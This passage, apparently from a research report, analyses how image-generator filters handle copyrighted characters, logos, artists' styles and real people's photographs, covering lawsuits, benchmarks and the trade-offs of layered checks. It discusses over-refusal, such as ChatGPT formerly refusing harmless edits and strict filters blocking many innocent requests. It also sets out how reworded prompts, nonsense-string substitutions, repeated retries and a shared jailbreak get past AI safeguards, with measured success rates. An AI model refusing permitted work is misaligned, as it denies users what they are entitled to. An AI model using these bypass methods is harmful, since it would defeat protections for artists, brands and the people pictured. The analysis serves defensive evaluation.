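Logos had the weakest protection. The three strictest models refused only 1–2% of logo prompts, compared with roughly 30–70% of prompts in the other categories. DALL·E 3 was the exception, refusing 24% of logo prompts, more than in any other category. Hoag and colleagues don't explain why the other companies rarely block logos. One likely reason is that logos appear in ordinary street scenes, on clothes and on shop fronts, so a strict filter would block many harmless pictures. Trademark law also depends mainly on how someone uses a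 sign in trade, which a filter cannot detect.

The copying rates are rough because the vision model that judged the pictures was right only 67.7% of the time on a separate test set, where answering "no" to every picture would have scored 53.5%, and it tended to report brands and characters that weren't there. The benchmark contains no harmless prompts, so Titan's 50% refusal rate could come from a precise filter or from one that also blocks many harmless requests. Some refusals may also be unrelated to copyright. Google's Imagen models refused superheroes more than three times as often as any other category, although Google's published list of filters doesn't mention characters. Superhero prompts might trip a violence filter instead.

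The test also doesn't show how many of the pictures were bypasses, because Hoag and colleagues didn't compare them with each service's rules. They tested nothing from Midjourney, and the OpenAI models they tested are older than ChatGPT Images 2.0.

### The Ghibli pictures

Within two days of the release of GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, people had filled social media with photographs redrawn to look like films from Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as his profile picture. *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* (Jackson, 2025) treated OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists' styles as the end of the trend.

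The refusal didn't cover the Ghibli pictures, though. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that week that the company blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles", so the pictures don't show whether the filter worked.

The distinction protects artists unevenly. Ghibli's look owes a great deal to its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive and, as Jackson noted, has called AI-generated art "creepy stuff". OpenAI's rule protects his style when a user asks for it by his name, but not when they ask for it by the studio's. One defence of the rule is that a studio's style is the work of many people and has often influenced a whole genre, but many of those people are living artists too.

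OpenAI's rules on style also seem to have loosened, although Jackson saw no change because OpenAI had announced the same refusal for living artists with DALL·E 3 in 2023. The extracted instructions that He and colleagues used were broader, telling ChatGPT to avoid the style of any artist, other creative professional or studio whose latest work was made after 1912, and to replace the name with a general description. If the instructions were genuine, OpenAI later dropped its protection for studios and for artists such as Picasso, who died in 1973.

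### Why nobody can measure a style filter

A check on names is fairly easy to build. Judging whether a picture copies an artist's style is much harder because it requires a similarity score and a threshold for what counts as copying. Researchers often use a model called the Contrastive Style Descriptor to turn each picture into a list of 768 numbers, then compare the lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. The descriptor's developers suggested that a score below 0.5 means an artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present.

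Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested an assumption behind that reading, that an artist's works resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's. For each artist k, Frochte calculated a gap:

gap(k) = w(k) − c(k)

Here w(k) is the median similarity between the artist's own works. Frochte defined c(k) as the highest median similarity between the artist's works and those of any other single artist. A negative gap means that, by this score, another artist's pictures are typically closer to the artist's work than the artist's own pictures are to each other.

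The gap (w − c) was negative for 20 of 89 artists whose work is in the public domain, meaning that their pictures scored as more similar to another artist's work than to one another. Pictures by the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai scored 0.449 for similarity to one another (w) and 0.534 for similarity to the work of the printmaker Tōshūsai Sharaku (c), a gap of −0.085. A filter that used this score to protect Kyōsai would tend to rate Sharaku's prints as more similar to Kyōsai's work than Kyōsai's own pictures are.

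Frochte then used four image generators to imitate eight of the artists. The score ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 pictures when that artist's gap was positive, but for 1 of 92 when it was negative. The results for individual artists are less certain than the overall rate, because only three of the 20 negative gaps were clearly below zero after Frochte accounted for the small number of works per artist.

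The problem grows with the number of artists because c(k) is the highest value over all the other artists, so adding more can lower a gap but never raise it. In a collection of 1,639 artists, 39% had negative gaps, and a commercial filter might have to cover many more artists. Frochte's corrections helped a little but couldn't separate artists who worked in the same tradition.

Other similarity scores can differ depending on what they measure. *Back to Back with a Copy* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026) used five vision models to compare AI imitations of twelve contemporary artists with the originals. A newer generator came closer to the originals than an older one in subject matter, but did slightly worse on colour and texture. A filter that measured colour and one that measured subject matter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same generator. *Identifying Prompted Artist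 Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that resemblance to the named artist's real work varied between generators and weakened as prompts became more complex.

No good measurement of style filters exists. Tests by Hoag and colleagues and by He and colleagues both left out style. An auditor could count how often a service refuses requests that name living artists, but there is no agreed test for whether the pictures that get through copy an artist's style. Copyright law doesn't provide one, because it doesn't protect style as such. Filters on a hosted service also can't stop people from running their own model with an adapter trained on one artist's pictures.

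### The studios against Midjourney

The court cases reveal details about filters that outside testers cannot see, such as what a company blocks and what its customers ask for. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to its image generator, in a federal court in California on June 11, 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes it as the first such case from major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company.

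Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) treats the missing filters as evidence that Midjourney's copying was deliberate. The studios alleged that Midjourney drew Darth Vader or the Minions in response to simple prompts that named them. They argued that the company could have rejected such prompts or screened the images it generated, as other AI services did, and that it already had technical measures against violence and nudity. *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, a summary of the case by the law firm Sterne Kessler, adds that Midjourney already blocked some political propaganda and hate speech and could terminate the accounts of repeat infringers. When the studios wrote to Midjourney before suing, the company told Disney that it was reviewing the letter and didn't reply to Universal, eWeek reported.

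These are allegations, and the claim about other services overstates how well they filter prompts. All eleven commercial generators in Hoag and colleagues' test refused some prompts, but only three refused often. Still, Midjourney's existing filters make it hard to argue that blocking prompts was technically impossible.

The studios also named a third safeguard, controlling the training data, according to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025). That might not be enough by itself. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man from CommonCanvas, a model trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Such photographs may include costumes, toys and murals, so a model could learn a character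 without any studio artwork. The paper gives a few examples but does not report how often they occur, so training on licensed photographs may still greatly reduce copying.

Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September 2025 over characters including Batman and the Joker (Huewire, *Warner Bros. Sues Midjourney*, 2025). It also alleged that Midjourney at first stopped subscribers from turning infringing images into videos, then lifted the restriction. If that is true, Midjourney had a working filter and chose to remove it. The court merged the two cases in November 2025.

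Midjourney's main defence is fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Midjourney argues that the studios use generative AI themselves and may train models on other people's work (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). It says this would show that the industry regards such copying as fair.

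In June 2026, magistrate judge Joel Richlin rejected most of Midjourney's request for documents on that subject, and the company asked for a review. Richlin also ruled that the studios needn't reveal the prompts they had tried while preparing the case but left out of their complaints. Those prompts could have shown how many attempts each copy took.

The law professor Rebecca Tushnet criticised that part of the ruling in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), arguing that it makes evidence about guardrails harder to obtain, although many people consider the difficulty of producing a copy relevant to fair use. Tushnet suggested shifting the burden of proof, so that a company would first have to show that it had tried to prevent copying and the studios would then have to show that its guardrails failed. On the related question of training, He and colleagues thought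 American law might allow it if developers also prevent close copies in the output. If courts agree, a good filter could help a company defend how it trained its model.

Richlin mentioned that Midjourney's subscribers had entered tens of millions of prompts associated with the studios' works, and that the two sides were agreeing on a method for sampling them. These prompts could be better evidence than any audit because they come from ordinary customers. If many of them named a character, a simple name check could have stopped those that did, though it would miss prompts that only described one. The court hasn't published a breakdown of the prompts.

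In March 2026 the US Supreme Court narrowed one of the studios' claims, that Midjourney is responsible for its subscribers' copying. It ruled in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider, that this kind of liability requires intent. According to *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, a guide by the law firm FKKS, a copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the company actively induced the copying or that its service has no substantial lawful use. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reported that Midjourney asked the judge in July to reject the claim on the grounds that the studios hadn't alleged it encouraged infringement. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims over intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

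A company can fail to install a filter without encouraging anyone to copy, so the missing safeguards alone may not prove intent under *Cox*. They could matter more alongside Midjourney's alleged use of the characters in its own marketing. The studios also claim that Midjourney itself makes the copies, and that claim doesn't depend on this test.

By mid-October 2026 the company's motion was still pending, and the court hadn't decided whether Midjourney's copying was fair use. On September 29 Richlin approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its image model and for its video model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

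### Blocked prompts and stray watermarks

A prompt filter helped end part of Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued in London in 2023. During the trial in June 2025, it dropped its claim that Stable Diffusion's pictures copied its photographs. Stability had by then blocked the prompts Getty relied on, so Getty already had most of what it could have won on that claim. Getty also dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

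Blocking a known list of prompts is much easier than preventing copying in general. The case didn't test whether other requests would produce similar pictures. When Hoag and colleagues tested prompts for characters, celebrities and logos, Stability's models refused only about 1% of them.

Some Stable Diffusion pictures also carried imitations of the watermarks that Getty and its iStock brand print across preview images. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that a few of these pictures, from early versions of the model, infringed Getty's trademarks. It described the infringement as extremely limited and in the past. The court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, over the model itself, ruling that the model doesn't store copies of the photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal.

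The model was trained on so many watermarked photographs that it sometimes generated the mark as if it were a normal part of a photograph. Users had no reason to ask for a watermark, so a check on their prompts would have missed most cases. A provider can instead clean the training pictures or check the output. A watermark check is easier to build than a style filter because the mark has a fixed shape.

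### Letters and licences

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI for three years, for use in Sora videos, and to take a $1 billion stake in the company, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. A licence like this complicates filtering because the same character is allowed on one service and forbidden on another, and a filter that blocked it everywhere would refuse pictures the owner had licensed. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, so there was little time to see how a filter would handle licensed characters.

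Disney wrote to Google that month, demanding that its AI services stop copying Disney's characters. Hoag and colleagues tested Google's models three months later, but they didn't report Disney's characters separately, so their results can't show whether the letter changed anything. In early 2026 Disney sent a similar demand to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, over its video generator Seedance 2.0. ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards. Testing the same requests before and after would show whether it did, but Seedance wasn't among the fourteen generators that Hoag and colleagues tested.

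## Why can a reworded request get through?

A service that now refuses a request may still accept it when reworded. The rules are about what a picture shows, but a prompt check examines only the words. Many wordings lead to the same picture, and a list of banned names covers only a few of them.

### Two readings of the same words

People caption pictures of the same senator or cartoon mouse in many ways, so a generator trained on those captions links many wordings to similar visual patterns. Its text encoder, which turns a request into numbers, tends to give similar numbers to requests that describe similar things. A request can therefore lead the generator to the right patterns without using the exact name.

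A blocklist matches spelling, so it misses a request that describes a person or brand without using a listed name. A trained classifier is more flexible, but its training set is far smaller than the generator's set of captions, and *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) notes that such filters perform poorly on requests unlike their training data.

A reworded request gets through when it makes the generator draw Senator Wrenfield but the check doesn't recognise it as being about her. The company can keep adding to the requests that the check recognises, but nobody can list every request that would produce a picture of her, because there is no limit to the ways of phrasing one. This is why some generators drew famous characters from a description alone.

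A large language model is better at checking prompts because it can often work out whom a description refers to. OpenAI now uses language models to check prompts for its image generator. Some reworded requests can still get through. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so the same request can produce a recognisable face on one try and a stranger on the next, and a prompt check can't predict which. The generator may also have learned links between words and faces that the checking model hasn't.

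Some researchers therefore try to check the generator's encoding of a request instead of the user's wording. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes an earlier system, GuardT2I, which uses a language model to turn this encoding back into plain language. A filter can then check the resulting text.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) proposes a check that runs while the picture is forming. Many diffusion models make two predictions at every step, one guided by the request and one without it, and the difference between them reflects what the request adds to the picture. The check uses internal signals from these predictions during the first few steps and can stop an unsafe picture before it is finished. Other systems turn the half-finished picture into a rough image and run an image filter on it. All these methods need access to the generator's internals, which the company running a hosted service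 has but an outside supplier of filters usually doesn't.

### A test of four filters

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, measured how much rewording weakens different filters. They used the policies of seven image generators and technology companies to draw up six categories of risky content: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. These divide into 14 subcategories, including logos, cartoon characters and political figures. The benchmark's 6,432 prompts include some based on the logos of 200 large companies and others based on Disney and Pokémon characters.

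The researchers tested four filters, separately and together. One blocks any prompt that contains a listed keyword. Another is a classifier trained to spot unsafe text. The other two check the output, one mainly for nudity and one for other offensive or disturbing content.

The rewording test applied five automated rewording methods to 50 prompts from each subcategory. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, then generated the pictures. An attempt succeeded if it passed the filter and at least one of two pictures showed the forbidden content, according to a vision model that had been told what to look for. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate for plain requests, followed by the rate for the most successful rewording method.

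| Filter | Logos | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0% → 28% | 0% → 58% | 2% → 60% |
| Text classifier | 66% → 80% | 66% → 76% | 16% → 54% |
| Image filter for nudity | 82% → 88% | 80% → 88% | 90% → 96% |
| Image filter for other content | 82% → 88% | 74% → 84% | 82% → 88% |
| All four together | 0% → 22% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 10% |

The table above uses the column order from the paper's chart, because some column headings in the paper's own table of rewording results seem to be in the wrong order. Under the printed headings, the text classifier let through 16% of plain logo requests, but the paper's main results put that figure at 63%. The chart's order gives 66%, a much better match. Under the printed headings, the keyword filter would have let through 74% of reworded requests for logos and 82% for cartoon characters. The order doesn't affect the average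 across all 14 subcategories, which rose from 2% to 64% for the keyword filter when requests were reworded.

The keyword filter's near-perfect scores on plain requests overstate how well it would work in practice, because the researchers built its lists from the names in the benchmark's own prompts. The lists had 440 entries for logos, 202 for political figures and 198 for cartoon characters. A real service can't build a list from requests its users haven't sent yet. Names are also harder to cover than other risky content. A single keyword was enough to catch about 90% of the prompts about drug crime, but no small set of words covers hundreds of politicians and brands.

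The text classifier and the two image filters failed for a different reason. Their builders trained them to find sexual, violent or disturbing material, not logos or characters. They let most logos and characters through without any rewording, so rewording could make little difference.

Every row used the same old generator, so the differences between rows come from the filters and the wording. The percentages are weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Gemini perform today, because both have newer filters and newer generators. It is hard to predict how a newer generator would change the results. It may ignore garbled text that an older model happened to respond to, but it also follows descriptions better and draws more accurately. Without any filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the requested logo for 74% of the prompts, and HiDream, the newest model in the test, did so for 97%.

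Each cell has only 50 requests, so a figure near the middle of the range could be off by about 14 percentage points either way. The benchmark also counts any picture of a political leader as risky. OpenAI and Google now allow many such pictures, so some of these successes wouldn't be bypasses on their services.

### Layers and retries

Suppose a prompt check misses 10% of forbidden requests and an output check misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, a forbidden request gets past both 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of the time.

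That figure is for one try. If every try has the same independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − 0.98^n

If the two checks together miss 2% of forbidden requests and each try is independent, a user's chance of getting at least one through is 18% after 10 tries, 64% after 50 and 98% after 200. To keep the chance below 5% over 50 tries, the combined miss rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand, a twentieth of the current rate. Limiting the user to two tries would also keep the chance below 5%, without improving either check.

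In OpenAI's own tests, which are a more realistic starting point, the main Images 2.5 model showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts written to provoke one. At that rate, fifty independent tries would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. But the rate is an average over very different prompts, and the tries may not be independent. If about one prompt in a hundred always worked and the rest never did, repeating a single prompt fifty times would not improve the odds. A determined user, however, changes the wording after each refusal and may learn from it, which would make later tries more likely to succeed.

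The other assumption is that the checks' mistakes are unrelated. In the worst case, the output check misses everything that the prompt check misses, and 10% of forbidden requests get past both. At least one of ten tries would then succeed about 65% of the time.

Two checks are likely to make the same mistakes if they work on the same information, as Zhang and colleagues' results show for checks on text. One rewording method replaced risky words with nonsense strings that the generator still responded to. Averaged over all the subcategories, it succeeded 64% of the time against the keyword list, 23% against the text classifier, which could still detect the meaning, and 5% against all four filters together. Another method rewrote the whole request in indirect language, which could defeat both text filters at once. It succeeded 41% of the time against the keyword list, 52% against the classifier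 and 25% against all four.

Checks from different companies can share weaknesses too. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a prompt that had got past ChatGPT's image safeguards also worked on Grok.

Checks on words and checks on pictures seem to overlap much less in what they miss. In the standard mode of Images 2.0, a forbidden picture that got past one of OpenAI's layers was only somewhat more likely to get past the other. In the model's "thinking" mode, the two layers' mistakes were close to independent, with the prompt layer catching 48% of all the forbidden pictures and 46% of those that the image layer missed.

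However, those tests used a fixed set of prompts, so OpenAI's figures don't measure how often someone who keeps rewording a request finds a version that both layers miss.

The thinking mode's results also show why rates from separate tests can't simply be multiplied. This mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures than the standard mode, but the two filters together caught only 87.5% of them, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode. The requests that still produced forbidden pictures were probably the least obvious, and so harder for the filters to catch. When a company improves one layer, later layers receive a harder mix of cases, and their catch rates can fall even though the filters haven't changed. The whole system performed about equally well in both modes, giving a safe result for 99.1% of attempts in the standard mode and 99.2% in the thinking mode.

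A limit on retries caps the number of chances a user gets, which another filter can't do. A daily limit on pictures would also restrict ordinary users, who often ask for ten versions of a birthday card. A service could instead count refusals, or count repeated attempts at the same person or character under different wordings. Counting repeated attempts is harder to build, because the service has to recognise that two differently worded requests describe the same picture, which is the problem the prompt check already had. A user can also avoid these limits by spreading attempts over several accounts.

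*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) argues that a clear refusal shows a persistent user where the boundary lies. Its proposed system suppresses the part of the picture that would be unsafe and follows the rest of the request, instead of refusing outright. A persistent user then learns less from each failed try, but an honest user may never find out that the request broke a rule or that the filter made a mistake. Outside auditors would also lose the refusals that many of them count.

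### What strictness costs

If a company made its checks stricter in response, most of the people it then refused would have done nothing wrong, just as most flags from He and colleagues' character detector would be mistakes.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. If its check catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it blocks 900 forbidden requests and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless requests for each forbidden one.

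If the company tightens the check until it catches 99% of forbidden requests, and this raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the check stops 90 more forbidden requests but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 for each additional forbidden request stopped. The exact numbers depend on the check, but the last few forbidden requests are generally the hardest to catch without blocking harmless ones, because they look most like harmless requests. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 40 million wrongly refused requests.

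How a company combines its checks also affects which requests get through. If any check can refuse a request and the checks make unrelated mistakes, their miss rates multiply and their false-alarm rates roughly add up. Two such checks with false-alarm rates of 1% and 2% would together refuse 2.98% of harmless requests. OpenAI saw this effect when it let GPT-4o's chat model refuse image requests as well.

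The alternative is to send only flagged requests to a slower and better check, and to refuse a request only if both checks flag it. Suppose the better check also catches 95% of the forbidden requests among the 10,890 flagged in the first example and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The service then stops 855 forbidden requests and blocks about 500 harmless ones. Compared with using the first check alone, it lets through 45 more forbidden requests and spares about 9,500 harmless ones. That trade seems clearly worth making for an ordinary logo or a mild caricature. For sexual images of real people, where each miss can do serious and lasting harm, a company could reasonably refuse on the first flag.

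Outsiders can rarely check which choice a company has made. *Disciplined Diffusion* criticises existing safeguards for high false-alarm rates, but few public measurements come from live services. OpenAI published wrongful-refusal figures for GPT-4o's generator. Its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report how many forbidden pictures got through, but not how many harmless requests were refused. A company that reports only how many forbidden pictures got through can improve that figure by refusing more requests of every kind.

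### The picture has to stay recognisable

People who try to get around a filter can word a request in many ways, but they have much less freedom with the picture. A fake photograph of a senator is useless if nobody recognises the senator, and counterfeit packaging needs a logo that shoppers know. A check on the generated image can therefore look for the same face or logo, whatever wording produced it.

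Results for hosted services show this advantage. In both modes of Images 2.0, OpenAI's image layer caught more of the forbidden pictures than its prompt layer. The gap was wider in the thinking mode, where the image layer caught 77% and the prompt layer 48%. *PC²* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-based image services blocked all 240 plain requests for controversial pictures of public figures but let through up to 86% of reworded ones. A defence that checked both the request and the finished picture cut this to 11%.

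Zhang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that risky prompts are generally easier to identify than risky pictures, but their keyword list contained the names in the test and their image filters had never been trained to find logos, characters or politicians. A separate experiment in the same paper, which tested whether vision models could find forbidden content in pictures, gives a better idea of what an output check could do. Given only a general definition of the category, the model that did best overall in the final test recognised 64% of the logos, 52% of the cartoon characters and 97% of the political figures. Given a description of the specific thing to look for, such as one company's logo, it recognised 95%, 85% and 96%. Another model went from recognising almost no logos to recognising 90% of them.

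So an output check can work well if it has a precise target. The experiment made this easier than it would be in practice by giving the model the right description for each picture. A live service doesn't know in advance whose face or logo might appear, so it has to compare each picture with everything on its list. The scores also cover only pictures that contained forbidden content, so they don't measure how many harmless pictures the models would have flagged.

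False alarms become more common as the list of protected people grows. Face-matching systems turn a face into numbers and compare them with the numbers stored for each protected person. If a single comparison wrongly matches a stranger once in a million times, a list of 100 people will trigger a false match for about one face in 10,000. A list of 10,000 people will trigger one for about one face in 100, the same 1% rate that blocked 9,990 harmless requests in the earlier example. A service can protect a short list of heads of state very strictly, but it would have to accept more mistakes to give everyone the same protection. Private people would also have to provide a picture of their face before the check could recognise them.

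Some subjects are also harder to define than others. A logo has a definite shape, although it may be tiny or half hidden in a street scene. A cartoon character can appear in any pose and in many drawing styles, which may explain why the vision model did worse on characters than on logos or politicians. There is no agreement on what a filter should look for to detect an artist's style.

Output checks are a reason to rely less on the wording of a request, but even a perfect match can't settle questions of intent, consent or licensing. For those, a service still needs the request and the conversation around it. Output checks also run only after the service has spent the computing power to make the picture, which is one reason to keep a quick prompt check for obvious cases.

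## What happens when users upload a photograph or combine tools?

An uploaded photograph removes most of the information a prompt check relies on, because the text no longer has to say whom to draw. A user who uploads a photograph of Senator Wrenfield, for example, might type only a request for a different coat. Digital Camera World reported this gap in Gemini's refusals in 2025.

### The face is already in the picture

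Putting a chosen person into new pictures used to require fine-tuning a model on a set of photographs of them, but today's editors need only one photograph. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) explain in *VETO* that the editor keeps taking details from the photograph throughout the process. Human raters judged 150 edits that moved the subject of a picture into a new scene, and accepted 89% of those made by FLUX.2, an editor with open weights, and 59% of those made by the smaller FIBO-Edit.

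Commercial editing is also quick and cheap. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) used five commercial editing set-ups to preview cosmetic surgery on invented faces and reports a median of 48 seconds and about five US cents per picture.

OpenAI promoted the image model it released in December 2025 partly on its ability to change only what the user asked for and keep people's appearance consistent, according to PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Adds Realism to Its Powerful Image Generator* (2025). That ability is useful for removing a stranger from a family portrait, but it also helps make a faked picture of a senator in a bar convincing.

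Grebe and colleagues point out that a seemingly harmless instruction can hurt a particular person. Adding a glass of wine to a holiday snapshot is trivial for most people, but it could end the career of a senator who has spoken publicly about giving up drinking. OpenAI's September 2026 system card describes a combined check of picture and instruction that isn't in the April one. This check should catch a plainly malicious instruction, but it can't catch the glass of wine unless it also identifies the person in the photograph.

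Uploads weaken brand filters in the same way, because a user can supply the logo or cartoon character as a picture. Matching a logo raises no privacy problem, but designers and shop owners often upload their own logos, so recognising a logo wouldn't show whether the user had the right to use it.

### What recognising people would involve

To apply a rule about a particular person, the service has to run face matching on every upload, which means scanning everyone pictured, including bystanders who never agreed to its terms. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for $1,000 or more if a company doesn't. European data protection law bars companies from using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

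Group photographs also raise the chance of a false match, which is already higher when the list of protected people is long. If each face has a 1% chance of being wrongly matched to someone on the list, a photograph of six friends has about a 6% chance of at least one false match.

These errors affect some people more than others. Someone who resembles a listed actor would match in nearly every photograph, so the service would keep refusing to edit their own pictures. An appeal could fix this, but the person would probably have to prove their identity to the company first.

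Most people are not on any filter's list, and a company could protect them only by collecting faces on a huge scale. Clearview AI did this when it built a face search engine from billions of pictures on the web, and several European regulators fined it for doing so. A database that protected everyone from unwanted edits would also let whoever held it identify almost anyone.

### Refusing all edits, or some

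The simplest rule is to refuse any edit of a photograph that shows a real person. The service then only has to detect a face, not identify it, which avoids most of the legal problem. OpenAI came close to this with the first version of Sora, which it opened to more users in December 2024. In a letter posted on Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI said it was limiting uploads of people to a small group of users at first because of possible misuse, although artists had told it the feature had creative value.

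A blanket rule against images with faces would mostly affect people who are editing pictures of themselves and their families. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of people who used AI to edit their own photographs, found that their most common aim was to strengthen the mood of a memory. One participant rated a picture with added sunshine as "more real" than the original, taken on a cloudy day. The rule would also block surgery previews, and even pictures of invented people, because a filter that only detects faces can't tell a lifelike invented face from a real one.

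A service can instead refuse certain kinds of edit. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, it announced tighter limits on what users could make from images of real people, with the strongest safeguards for nudity and graphic violence (quoted in *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*). This approach suits sexual edits well because they do severe harm when the person hasn't agreed, as happened when users had Grok alter women's photographs, and few people lose much if a general-purpose service refuses them all.

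Other kinds of edit are harder to sort, because the same instruction can produce a costume idea for one user and defamation for another. Jang, in remarks quoted by the technology site BGR, said that ChatGPT used to refuse requests to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian. Jang thought these refusals implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. That is a good reason to allow the edits, but people have since used changes in celebrities' weight to invent stories about illness and divorce.

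The study of personal photographs suggests a rule against altering faces as one compromise. Its participants disliked changes to faces most and broadly accepted changes to the surroundings, so the rule would block few edits they want. But it would do little against political fakes, which usually keep the real face and change the surroundings.

### Asking for consent

To enforce its rule against editing a real person's picture without their explicit consent, OpenAI needs a way to establish consent. The simplest is to have users declare that they have it, as Sora did for photographs of friends and family. This gives the company grounds to act against an account later and may make an honest user stop and think, but anyone prepared to publish a fake will also make a false declaration.

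For its cameo feature, Sora scanned the user's face and checked that a live person was in front of the camera. An OpenAI spokesperson described the feature to CyberScoop as "fully opt-in, backed by video-and-audio verification". This kind of check compares one live face with one claimed identity, so its false matches don't increase with the number of people it protects.

Sora's safeguards against impersonation didn't hold up well against a skilled attempt. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reported that Reality Defender got past them for every public figure it tried to impersonate. OpenAI replied that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Reality Defender had a commercial interest in the result, but OpenAI did not dispute it in its reply.

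Companies could also ask for official identity documents. Fred Heiding, a research fellow at Harvard, told Ostrovsky that this would make users more accountable and help authorities trace crimes, but would take away the anonymity people value. The documents would establish only who holds the account, not whether the people in an uploaded photograph consented to its use. A wedding photograph with forty guests would need consent from all forty, and people who have died can't consent.

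People who consent to one use of their likeness haven't consented to every use. The boxer Jake Paul let other people use his cameo, and within days viral Sora videos showed him shoplifting and holding up a convenience store. Scientific American reported that he then posted a video threatening to sue. According to OpenAI, Sora later let people choose stricter settings for their own characters, which limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. A consent system needs settings like these, and someone has to decide what counts as embarrassing.

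### Matching against a list

With a list of protected people, ordinary users don't have to do anything, and they never notice the list unless they match someone on it. OpenAI's opt-out for public figures is such a list, but the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't describe how the company applies it to an uploaded photograph.

Everyone else would have to give each service a separate face scan to join its list. The Business & Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* reproduces a civil society statement with a related complaint about Sora, that controls inside one app are not enough when ordinary people can't detect or challenge misuse of their likeness across the web.

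When a filter finds a match, the service can alter the picture instead of refusing the request. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) proposes a method that replaces a celebrity's likeness in the finished picture and preserves the other details. A user with a harmless aim would still get most of the picture. The method can't protect people whom the service doesn't recognise unless it changes every face, and then users couldn't edit a family photograph without changing the faces in it.

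A service can set different rules for different edits. The user's word is probably enough for brightening a sky. For a lifelike picture of a recognisable person in a scene that never happened, a live check on the person shown seems worth the inconvenience. Determined fraudsters may beat it, but most people who would misuse a classmate's or colleague's photograph are far less skilled than Reality Defender. Satirists couldn't meet that condition, since politicians won't agree to be mocked, but the service could still let them make pictures that are obviously illustrations.

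### Photographs that editors refuse

People can also try to protect their pictures before anyone uploads them. The major commercial editors check an uploaded picture before they edit it. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes changes to a photograph, too small for people to notice, that lead this check to mistake it for forbidden content. The service then refuses to edit the picture, whatever the instruction.

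The method succeeded more than 88% of the time on each of the editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI, where earlier protective methods mostly failed. It stayed largely effective after ordinary image processing but was weaker against people who could run other AI models on the picture first. Nasery and colleagues call full protection against such people an open problem.

This protection also works only because the filter makes mistakes. A company that improves its filter to stop refusing harmless photographs may unintentionally remove the protection. It also protects individual pictures rather than the person in them, so every photograph already online remains usable.

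### Few measurements

Very little published research shows how often services refuse to edit photographs of real people. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) comes closest. It tests commercial editing systems on safe and unsafe pictures paired with harmful, neutral and risk-reducing instructions, and measures how often each system blocks harmful edits, neutral edits of unsafe pictures, and benign edits that it should allow. As the title suggests, the systems respond to the text and largely overlook the picture. But the test counts a picture as unsafe only if its content is unsafe. An ordinary portrait of someone who never agreed to the edit would count as safe, so the test can't measure how well a service protects likeness. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also give no separate rate for real people or for edits of their photographs.

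Researchers have ethical reasons not to test harmful edits on photographs of real people. Grebe and colleagues, who studied defamatory and violent edits, therefore generated every person in their 300 test cases. Invented faces are a fair substitute for private individuals, since a service can't identify either, but they don't show how a service treats a face it recognizes. Photographs of volunteers who had agreed to specific edits would be better, but their consent would make the edits legitimate under OpenAI's rules, and the service would have no way of knowing they had consented.

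### Splitting the work between services

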